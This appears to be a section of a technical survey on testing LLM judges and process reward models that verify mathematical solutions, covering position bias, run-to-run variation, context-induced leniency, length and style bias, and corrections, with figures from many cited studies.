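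Some papers report only how often the judge picks the solution listed first. In the example, it does so in 220 of 400 comparisons, or 55%. This looks harmless because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, the figure would be exactly 50% with the same flip rate. When r is the share of first-place choices over both orders, 2r − 1 equals the share of pairs on which the judge picked the solution listed first in both orders, minus the share on which it picked the one listed second in both. The lowest flip rate that could have produced r is therefore the absolute value of 2r − 1, or 10% here.

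If the judge can also return a tie, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a pair judged in both orders: the same winner twice, opposite winners, a tie in one order only, and a tie twice. A judge that always returns a tie never flips, so a low flip rate means little without the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner twice.

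### Combining the two verdicts

A tester who asks in both orders needs a rule for pairs whose verdicts conflict. The strictest rule keeps only the pairs whose verdicts agree. In the example, this leaves 160 pairs, and the judge is right on 140 of them, or 87.5%. The other 40 pairs have no verdict and are probably harder than the rest, so 87.5% overstates how well the judge would do on all 200.

A benchmark can keep those pairs and count them as failures. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this on JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right in both orders, which would give 70% in the example. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.3% by this measure and DeepSeek-R1 68.9%. A judge that guesses at random on each comparison would score 25% on average, rather than the usual 50%, and one that always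 picks the first response would score 0.

A system that has to choose one solution cannot leave a pair undecided. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses knockout comparisons to pick a solution, keeping a preference if it is the same in both orders and otherwise picking at random. With this rule, the example judge would be right on 160 pairs on average, or 80%, which is no better than asking once in a random order. The second query shows which verdicts to distrust, but a random pick doesn't use that information.

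Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, allowed ties when they compared solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. If the judge picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other, they accepted the winner. If it picked different winners, they recorded a tie. Accepting the winner makes sense when the judge has a mild, consistent bias towards one position, since the bias could cancel a slight preference in one order and reinforce it in the other. But a single random verdict would produce the same pattern, so the rule also accepts some winners that the judge picked only by chance. When exactly one solution is correct, recording contradictory verdicts as a tie also means failing to identify it.

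Another approach is to estimate the pull and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model the probability p that a judge prefers response i to response j as

log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b,

where the s terms are the judge's underlying scores for the responses, a is 1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's order effect. Suppose the scores differ by 0.4 and b is 1. The judge then prefers i 80% of the time when i comes first and 35% when it comes second. Without the order effect it would prefer i 60% of the time, slightly more than the average of the two. This method uses every verdict, but it assumes that b is the same for every pair a judge sees. Cai and colleagues tested it on human-preference data, and the results on competition mathematics below suggest that the assumption can fail there.

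### Bias, random variation and close calls

Random variation can also flip a verdict, but repeated runs can separate it from the effect of order. Let p be the probability that a judge chooses A when A comes first, and q the probability that it chooses A when A comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) if A comes first and 2q(1 − q) if A comes second. Subtracting the average of the two same-order probabilities from the opposite-order probability leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if order makes no difference.

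A judge that picks at random has no position bias, but it still changes its verdict on half of all pairs when the order is swapped. If a judge picks solution A with probability p = 0.9 when A is shown first and q = 0.6 when A is shown second, two runs in opposite orders disagree 42% of the time. Two runs in the same order disagree 33% of the time, averaged over both orders. Most of the disagreement between opposite orders is therefore random, even though order changes the judge's chance of picking A by 30 percentage points. Separating random disagreement from the effect of order takes at least two runs in each order.

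Random variation differs between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated comparisons of chat responses ten times in a fixed order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 76% to 82% of items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed the answers of two closed models about as often as asking again did, so a flip rate for those models would be almost no evidence of an order effect. Yagubyan (2026) reports in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that 13.6% of repeated verdicts departed from the majority, but the order of the responses was random across the repetitions, so this figure combines random variation with any effect of order.

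Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, removed random variation by having four small open-weight judges always choose the most probable next word. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed none of 100 JudgeBench verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. On the full set of 534 pairs, the flip rates were 31.5% to 50.4%. Order clearly caused these flips, but the judges may still have been unsure, because under this setting even a judge that is almost evenly split will give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. Any small change in the prompt might change that verdict.

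Brocai and Becker argue that most flips occur between texts of nearly equal quality and do little damage, because either verdict is defensible and the error hardly affects a ranking built from many comparisons. They tested judges on school texts that teachers had ranked by readability. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the most closely matched quarter of pairs and on 96% of the most unequal quarter. If uncertainty alone caused the flips, they should favour each position about equally, but 97% of this model's flips favoured the first. On student essays, 97% favoured the second. When two texts are close in quality, position seems to decide the verdict, in a consistent direction within each task.

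The argument that close calls are harmless carries over poorly to mathematics, where two solutions can look alike even though only one is correct. For example, one solution to √(x+3) = x − 3 may keep the false root while the other discards it. A judge that changes its verdict when these solutions are swapped is wrong in one of the two orders. If both solutions are correct, or both are wrong, a flip doesn't affect accuracy. Testers should therefore report flip rates separately for pairs with exactly one correct solution and for all other pairs.

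A verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the judges' verdicts on pairs that did not flip matched the reference only 60% to 69% of the time. A judge's stated confidence is also a poor substitute for testing both orders. They tried to predict flips from the judge's confidence, the probabilities behind its verdict, the difference in length between the responses, and the response it chose. This predictor ranked a flipping pair above a stable one 51% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%, and 78% of the time for Qwen3-8B. A predictor that used the judge's internal activations reached 62% and 85%, respectively.

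### Measured rates

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the swap test on 1,120 answer pairs and found inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The pairs come from tasks that include factual questions, instruction following and safety as well as mathematics, so the rates are not specific to mathematical verification. The rates also include pairs judged a tie in only one of the two orders, so they are higher than they would be if only reversed winners counted.

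The same study gives separate results for mathematics. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. These are some of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy mathematics pairs | Inconsistent on hard mathematics pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.6% | 21.4% |
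| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 10.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12.6% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 65.3% |

The hard set more closely resembles choosing among one model's attempts at a problem, and even the best judge was inconsistent on about a fifth of its pairs. The measure uses no correctness labels, and two answers from the same model are often both right or both wrong, so it is unknown how many of these inconsistencies led to a wrong choice. The judges ran at their default settings, so random variation also contributed. Feng and colleagues also tested people, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones across all tasks. But a different person judged each order, so these figures measure disagreement between people rather than the effect of order on one person.

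Guan and Du measured how often their judges chose the first of two solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Judge | Model that wrote the solutions | First place chosen, AIME | First place chosen, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 32.2% | 34.8% |
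| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 68.2% |

Most of the rates are below 50%, so these judges usually leaned towards the second solution. Guan and Du call this lean mild, but it is stronger than that for GPT-5-mini. If every comparison produced a winner, the formula for r above implies that swapping the order would flip the verdict on at least 36% of GPT-5.2's AIME pairs and at least 30% of its HMMT pairs. However, the judges could also answer "no preference". If those answers were counted in the total, they would lower the first-place rate even without any bias, but they could not raise it to 68.2%. On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini leaned towards the second solution when judging one model's work and towards the first when judging another's, so a single correction for this judge would make one of the two cases worse.

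The direction of position bias also varies between judges outside mathematics. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 order-dependent verdicts that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave on summaries. The model chose the second place both times in 794 cases and the first place both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more even, choosing the second place both times in 68 cases and the first in 38. It is therefore unsafe to base a correction on the older assumption that judges favour whatever they read first.

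### An earlier audit in the same conversation

A verifier that marks one solution at a time can't have position bias in this sense, but its earlier work in the conversation may still affect its verdict. Developers often have one model check a solution, repair it and move on to the next. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether having checked and repaired one solution changes how a model marks an unrelated one.

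The human-labelled solutions came from ProcessBench. The main comparison used 465 correct solutions, so any error a model reported was a false rejection. A second set of 929 flawed solutions was used to measure false acceptances. Each model marked every solution eight times, with its reasoning mode off, under five wordings of the request. Each wording was identical in every condition, character for character, and only the conversation before it changed.

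In the main condition, that conversation contained the model's own audit of a different solution, a request to correct that solution, and the model's correction. Any earlier exchange might have had an effect, so the first control replaced the audit with a task of the same length, restating a problem in the model's own words. The second kept the audit but had the model restate its conclusion instead of correcting the solution. The third and fourth used audits of solutions that really were wrong, followed by a correction in one and a restatement in the other. The fifth contained only the audit.

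The table gives the results for the wording that Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose in advance. Changes in the false rejection rate are in percentage points.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate with no earlier conversation | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Restating a problem, compared with no conversation | +1.58 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Audit and repair, compared with restating a problem | −4.00 | −3.59 | −8.83 |
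| Repair, compared with restating the audit's conclusion | −1.31 | −2.35 | −3.13 |
| Audit of a wrong solution, compared with an ordinary audit | −0.51 | −3.83 | −5.62 |

The main effect, in the third row, appeared in all 15 combinations of model and wording, ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 points, and held up after correction for multiple comparisons. The finer contrasts were less stable, and the effect of the repair survived correction in only 10 combinations. An earlier study of conversation history had found that negative content makes later judgements more negative, which would predict more rejections after an audit that found an error. Ministral instead rejected fewer solutions after such an audit at all five wordings. The 35B model did so reliably at only one wording and the 27B model at none, but the test was weak for the 27B model because 37 of its 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring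 the solution correct. The content of the repair mattered for both Qwen models but not for Ministral, so no single mechanism explains the results for all three models.

Whether the earlier work was labelled as the model's own or another model's made little difference for the Qwen models. Telling a model in advance who would do a later repair had no detectable effect on any of the three models.

To find out whether the models had become more accurate or only more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri used two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of flawed solutions that the model rejects, F its false rejection rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then

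d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

d′ measures how well the model separates flawed solutions from correct ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to report an error. After an audit and repair, Ministral's false-alarm rate (F) fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its hit rate (H) from 96.9% to 95.7%. As a result, d′ changed little, from 1.37 to 1.40, while c rose from −1.18 to −1.02. c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained statistically significant after correction. None of the changes in d′ were significant after correction, although most were slightly positive and the design was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c.

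More leniency improved these models because they had been rejecting too much correct work. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false rejections by hand and found that 41 were plainly mistaken. But the benefit depends on how often the solver is right. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the false rejection rate fell by 3.5 points and the false acceptance rate rose by 1.6, so its overall accuracy would drop if fewer than about 31% of the solutions were correct. With reasoning turned on, the two Qwen models rejected only about 6% of correct solutions. The audit and repair still lowered that by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions no longer improved.

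The result may not extend to other verifiers. Before the experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models whose false rejection rates did not change when the models were explicitly told to be strict or lenient. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, showed a small effect in the opposite direction, an increase of 1.58 points. All the models were open-weight and moderately sized.

Apart from order, an earlier verdict on the same solution can also influence a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) included such a verdict in the prompt. When the verdict could be for or against the solution, it hardly changed the accuracy of the most robust judge but clearly lowered that of the least robust. This is a practical reason to run the second half of a swap test in a new conversation.

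### Where in the solution the error lies

An error detector reads steps in order, so it might catch early errors more or less easily than late ones. The evidence is mixed. *PRMBench* (2025) found that process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B judged wrong steps somewhat better the later they came, while proprietary language models did about equally well at every position. In *MPBench* (2025), which uses problems with images, the position of the error had little effect on judgements of single steps. *StepBench* (2026), which uses everyday procedures, found a large difference for a small model, Qwen3 4B, which identified the wrong step 59.7% of the time when it was last and 27.2% when it was first. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, at 77.0% and 64.9%.

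When a detector has to find the first wrong step, late errors will look harder to locate even if it scores every wrong step equally well, because each correct step before the error could trigger a false alarm. Suppose a process reward model wrongly scores 5% of correct steps below its cut-off, independently of one another. Its chance of reaching an error without a false alarm is 0.95 to the power of the number of correct steps before it. That is 86% for the flawed solution, where three correct steps (Steps 0, 1 and 2) precede the error in Step 3, and 60% with ten correct steps.

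The step a model blames also depends on the kind of error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) compared the step that models named with the true one. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step well after the actual error, but for missing or extra variables they tended to name one slightly too early. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a mistake may become visible only when a later step produces something inconsistent, which would explain the late answers. If misreadings usually occur near the start of a solution, a detector that is bad at finding misreadings will seem bad at finding early errors.

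These studies compare different errors at different places, so they can't separate the effect of position from that of the type of error or the length of the solution. A controlled test would move the same error by adding three true remarks about x² − 7x + 6 to the flawed solution, namely that its discriminant is 25, its roots add up to 7, and their product is 6. Adding them as separate steps after Step 1 moves the false claim from Step 3 to Step 6, while adding them after Step 3 leaves it at Step 3. Both versions contain the same sentences, so a consistent difference in how often a detector rejects them would be an effect of order.

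## Testing whether wording, length and layout change the verdict

Unlike the swap test, a test for style bias edits the solutions, so the tester must check that the mathematics is unchanged before comparing verdicts. The tester also needs a reverse test, which adds errors to the mathematics and keeps the style, because a verifier that ignores the mathematics may also ignore style and so pass the style test.

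### Running the paired-rewrite test

1. Collect correct and wrong solutions with reliable labels.
2. Rewrite each solution, changing one feature, such as its length or tone.
3. Have someone who has not seen the verifier's scores compare the two versions claim by claim. Discard the pair if the rewrite adds, drops or repairs a claim.
4. Run the verifier on both versions, several times if its verdicts vary, and compare the results for correct and wrong solutions separately.
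5. For the reverse test, insert an error into each correct solution, changing as few words as possible, and measure how far the scores fall.

Both tests below use the equation √(x+3) = x − 3. The rewrites apply to Step 3 of the flawed solution, and the inserted error goes into Step 3 of the correct one.

| Edit | Step 3 | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solution, unedited | The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 6. | Incorrect |
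| Informal wording | So there's two answers here, 1 and 6. | Incorrect |
| Longer wording | Having factored the quadratic, we can now state the result, which is that the equation has two solutions, namely x = 1 and x = 6. | Incorrect |
| Correct solution, unedited | With x = 6 both sides equal 3. With x = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. The only solution is 6. | Correct |
| Inserted error | With x = 6 both sides equal 3. With x = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 2. The solutions are 1 and 6. | Incorrect |

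The tester can also change the problem so that it no longer matches the solution. If the problem becomes √(x+10) = x − 3, the verifier should reject the unchanged solution, because 6 no longer solves the equation.

The check in point 3 matters most for wrong solutions, because a language model that rewrites a flawed solution may also correct it. Suppose 5% of the rewrites repair an error and the scores of those solutions rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The mean score over all pairs then rises by 0.03, as much as some of the effects below, even without any style bias.

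Each test also helps interpret the other's result. If formal wording changes a score by 0.05 and an inserted error changes it by 0.60, wording will change the verdict only in close cases. If the inserted error changes the score by only 0.04, the verifier is barely checking the mathematics, and the small effect of wording is no reason to trust it.

### Longer wording and extra steps

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *CoLD* that process reward models give longer steps higher scores even when the content is the same. They took solutions to competition and school-level problems and lengthened each step either by repeating it word for word or by having a DeepSeek model reword it at slightly greater length. The model was told to keep the number of steps and leave any mistakes in place. A manual check of 300 reworded pairs found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The longer versions consistently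 scored higher, but the researchers show this only as a plot of score against length and give no average change.

They explain the result with a causal diagram. A step S has a length L, a degree of correctness C and other features N, such as fluency, all of which affect the model's score P. A good verifier would rely only on the route S → C → P, while length bias follows the route S → L → P. In ordinary data, length and correctness are also related, since very short steps often leave out needed reasoning. Lengthening a step without changing its content isolates the route through L.

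*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that length had almost no effect on scores. Its test set, PRM-BiasBench, applies eight edits to solutions from ProcessBench: four keep the mathematics intact, and four damage it or break its connection to the problem. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and people inspected the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the mean change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

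| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits barely changed either model's scores, but the effect of damaging the mathematics was uneven. Inserting a false assumption lowered scores by an average of 0.78 points on the Qwen model and only 0.15 on the Skywork model. Even on the Qwen model, many scores fell by about 1 while a substantial share hardly moved. Some of these small changes may be defensible, depending on the marking standard. In one example, the edit adds the unsupported assumption that a and b are both greater than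 20 to a problem about remainders. A marker who forgives recoverable slips might accept it if no later step uses it.

The row for unrelated problems needs caution because Tiwari and colleagues' text and table disagree. They write that the Skywork model reliably penalises the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, and that the Qwen model largely misses it. The averages in their table put the two models in the opposite order.

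Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The models' scores changed unevenly when the logic was damaged, which does suggest weak verification. But the style edits can't show that the models reward fluency, because GPT-4o writes fluently and none of these edits was meant to make a solution clumsy. Stable scores on ordinary solutions also don't guarantee stable scores elsewhere. Rewording lowered scores in the same paper's training experiment, where a solver had learned to maximise the scores of a smaller Skywork model.

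In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found that adding whole steps had a much larger effect. They collected 4,687 solutions by Llama-3-70B, having prompted the model to insert errors into half of the original set. They then made three kinds of edit: adding steps that restate earlier work, reordering steps that don't depend on one another, and opening steps with confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition". The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

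| Model | Added restatements | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The 47.6% is a share of solutions, not an average rise in score, and it leaves out scores that fell. On Math-Shepherd, added restatements raised the scores of 22.4% of solutions by more than a tenth, but the mean score fell by 0.027. RLHFlow's low figures are weak evidence of robustness, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness.

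The same study also measured the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness. Adding restatements lowered it from 0.434 to 0.345 for the Qwen model and from 0.381 to 0.253 for Math-Shepherd. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra length alone does not seem to explain the drop.

Three annotators checked 500 of the edited solutions without knowing the scores. They judged that the edits preserved the reasoning in 96.4% of solutions with added restatements, 98.9% of those with confident phrases and 88.7% of those with reordered steps. The 98.9% figure overstates how neutral the confident phrases are. "Clearly" mostly affects tone, but "by definition" and "without loss of generality" are claims about why a step holds, so a strict marker could fault a step that uses them wrongly.

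### Why these results differ

Shihab and colleagues scored a solution by averaging its step scores, and averaging can produce inflation by itself. If a solution has k steps with mean score r̄, and an editor adds m steps with mean score r̄ₐ, the average changes by

m/(k + m) × (r̄ₐ − r̄).

The flawed solution from the first section has step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.30, which average 0.80. Adding four restatements that each score 0.97 raises the average to 0.89, a relative rise of just over 10%. The lowest score is still the false step's 0.30, and the product of all the scores falls slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24.

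This explains much of the apparent conflict between EST-PRM and PRM-BiasBench. Both tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so the choice of model can't be the reason. Tiwari and colleagues lengthened the wording inside existing steps and used the lowest step score as the solution's score, because the model was trained to locate the first error. An extra step can raise a minimum only by changing how the model scores the weakest step, but it raises an average whenever its own score is above that average. A large part of the 47.6% could therefore appear even if the model scored every step without regard to length.

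The disagreement between CoLD and PRM-BiasBench is harder to resolve, since both lengthened the wording within steps. Different measures may again be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores of individual steps, but a solution's overall score can stay the same even when most of its step scores change. Suppose four steps score 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.30, and longer wording adds 0.10 to each of the first three. The lowest score and the last step's score are both still 0.30, and Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork model.

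PRM-BiasBench also left little room for scores to rise. Changing the numbers in the problem lowered the Qwen model's scores by 0.85 on average, so the unedited solutions must have averaged at least 0.85, and longer wording could have raised that average by at most 0.15. Length bias does the most harm when it lifts a wrong solution above a cut-off. That effect would be hard to see in an average dominated by high-scoring solutions, but separate results for correct and wrong solutions would show it.

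Differences between models may matter here too, because Zheng and colleagues trained the main model in CoLD themselves, on human step labels. But the paper also contains indirect evidence about Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They used several process reward models to choose one of 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, where eight of the solutions were lengthened versions of the other eight. The Qwen model's choices were 30% longer on average than Math-Shepherd's and correct slightly less often (45.0% against 46.4%). A score difference of 0.01 can decide between a solution and its lengthened copy, so an effect too small to change most verdicts can still affect which solution is chosen.

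It appears that rewording usually has little effect on these models' solution scores and that extra steps can inflate an averaged score. The size of any preference for longer steps is still uncertain. A tester can avoid ambiguity by first recording the change in each step's score, then the change in the combined score the application will use.

### Subtracting the effect of length

CoLD adds three corrections for length bias. The simplest is a penalty proportional to the length of the step. The second is a bias estimator, a small model that learns the part of the score associated with length and wordiness. Its input is the step with random noise added to the tokens, which makes the content hard to use. The third is to train the estimator and the process reward model together, penalising correlation between the reward model's score and length while encouraging correlation between the estimator's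 output and length.

Let r be the reward model's score for a step, b the estimator's output, σ the function that squeezes b into the range from 0 to 1, and ℓ the length of the step. The corrected score is

r* = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ,

where c and α set the strength of the corrections. In terms of the causal diagram, the first term stands for the score that the step actually receives, and the other two approximate the score that its length would earn with the correctness removed. Nobody can observe a step that has a length but no content, so the subtraction depends on how well the estimator imitates one.

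The formula simplifies to (r − c)·σ(b) − αℓ, so the effect of the bias estimate depends on c. With c at 1.1, a value that worked well across solvers, r − c is always negative, so a higher bias estimate always lowers the score. With c at 0.7, the best value for one solver, a higher bias estimate raises the score of a step with r = 0.9, and only the length penalty counteracts this. Joint training has a different risk, because removing the correlation with length also removes some deserved credit if longer steps really are correct more often in the training data.

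Zheng and colleagues tested the corrections on the same sets of 16 solutions. The table shows the results for the reward model they trained themselves, on Llama-3-70B's solutions to MATH500 problems.

| Corrections | Chosen solutions that are correct | Average length, relative to no correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 100% |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 89% |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 94% |
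| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 67% |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 89% |
| All three | 49.2% | 56% |

Neither the penalty nor the estimator improved accuracy on its own. The fall in length comes partly from the test set, because choosing an original over its lengthened copy makes the selected solution shorter but no more correct. Accuracy is the better measure, and its gains varied widely. With all three corrections, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points for Llama-3-70B, but by only 0.2 and 1.0 points for two weaker solvers. For the more recent Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

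### Typesetting, grammar and tone

Most proofs by language models contain LaTeX, the code that typesets formulas, and dense LaTeX can make a proof look rigorous. Gonzalez and colleagues correlated the density of LaTeX in the QEDBench proofs with the scores that judges gave. The correlation was +0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, both highly significant. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which chance could explain. Even the largest correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

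A correlation is weaker evidence than a rewrite because dense markup may go together with correct mathematics. Proofs about differential equations, for example, probably contain more formulas than proofs in combinatorics, and the solvers did far better on differential equations. Even a perfect judge could therefore give higher scores to proofs with denser markup. However, GPT-5.2 Pro agreed best with the experts on the same proofs, and its scores did not follow density, as they should have if density were a good sign of quality. This contrast between judges is more informative than either positive correlation alone. Adding markup to a fixed set of proofs would test for bias more directly.

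*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested whether rewording school-style answers changes their grades. The mathematics part has 20 questions in algebra, geometry, statistics and arithmetic. The researchers wrote an answer to each in standard academic English, then produced one version with grammar errors, one in informal language (such as "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

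In mathematics, only one of the six combinations of judge and style showed a significant penalty. Qwen gave answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points less than the originals (p = 0.017). With six tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% if the tests are independent, and this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. For essays, under the same instructions, both judges penalised all three styles much more heavily, and Llama took an average of 1.90 points off informal essays.

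Jadhav and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that the judges graded mathematics fairly regardless of style. Llama deducted an average of 0.35 points for informal mathematics, but with 20 answers the 95% confidence interval runs from a bonus of about 0.3 points to a penalty of about 1 point. The judges also gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, and their grades had almost no correlation with the researchers' grades. The researchers rated every answer 7 or above, so the test included no clearly wrong solutions. It therefore measures whether poor style lowers a good answer's grade, but not whether polished style helps a wrong answer pass.

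In 2024, Stephan and colleagues examined that second possibility indirectly. They predicted most of their judges' verdicts from shallow features, such as short sequences of parts of speech. They also looked at pairs with exactly one correct solution. The judge usually chose the correct solution when the stronger solver had written it, in some cases almost always, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker solver had written it. The difference in the two solvers' overall ability accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

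Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, so their wrong solutions mislead the judge. But problems that a strong solver gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and the judge may make the same mistake as the strong solver, in which case it would prefer the wrong solution however it was worded. Rewriting each solution in the other solver's style would distinguish between these explanations. The judges, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, are now old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The confounding problem applies equally to newer models.

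### Valid but unusual methods

A correct solution can also take an unexpected route. For √(x+3) = x − 3, a solver could set u = √(x+3), so that x − 3 = u² − 6. The equation becomes u² − u − 6 = 0, which gives u = 3 or u = −2. Since a square root is never negative, u = 3 and x = 6. This solution differs from the usual one in its mathematics rather than its style, but a verifier should accept both.

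Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Ask-Before-Detection* that error detectors did worse on alternative solutions than on standard ones, though the models they tested are now several generations old. They started with 200 school-level word problems. For each one, GPT-4o condensed the standard solution into a single arithmetic expression, rearranged it into an equivalent one, and wrote a new solution that followed the rearranged form. The researchers discarded expressions that gave the wrong answer, and a graduate student picked the best alternative for each problem. The team then made four faulty versions of every solution, each with a different type of error. A detector had to name both the faulty step and the type of error, or recognise that the solution was correct.

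| Detector | Standard solutions | Alternative solutions | Alternative solutions, with the standard solution as a reference | Alternative solutions, with a matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 52.7% | 59.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2% | 55.6% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.3% | 38.8% | 43.5% | 60.8% |

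All five models were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate on alternative solutions than on standard ones, despite a prompt instruction to accept any reasonable solution. Providing a standard reference solution helped a little with alternative solutions and far more with standard ones, which widened the gap to 16–29 points. A reference that used the same approach as the solution nearly closed the gap, but it also made the task easier. The faulty versions were made from those same references, so a model could find many errors by looking for where the two texts differed.

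No reference exists for a route that a student has just invented, so Li and colleagues propose having the model write one. The model first separates the facts in the problem from the question. It then turns each step of the solution into a question, answers those questions from the facts alone, and compares its answers with the solution. For the flawed solution of √(x+3) = x − 3, the questions might be which equation results from squaring both sides, what its roots are, and which roots satisfy the original equation. Li and colleagues report that this reduced the gap and improved accuracy overall. The method depends on the model answering its questions correctly, because any mistake becomes part of the reference.

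Li and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity. Detectors were more accurate when the language models assigned a higher probability to a solution's text, and alternative solutions tended to have lower probabilities. This is another correlation, and the researchers had to use probabilities from open models in place of those from closed ones.

Later studies suggest that the problem persists, although their evidence is less direct. In 2026 tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected some correct proofs that used equivalent formulations. In QEDBench, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 scored proofs about algorithms on average 0.05 and 0.07 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think these judges probably penalised correct pseudocode that departed from familiar templates, but they did not test this by giving the judges the same result in familiar and unfamiliar forms.

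## Testing whether a judge prefers its own solution in a comparison

Authorship should not affect a verdict either, but its effect is harder to test than that of order or wording because models differ in how often their solutions are right. When only one of two solutions is right, it is usually the stronger solver's. A judge that often chooses its own solutions may therefore be the stronger solver, so this is not evidence of bias unless the tester knows which solutions were correct.

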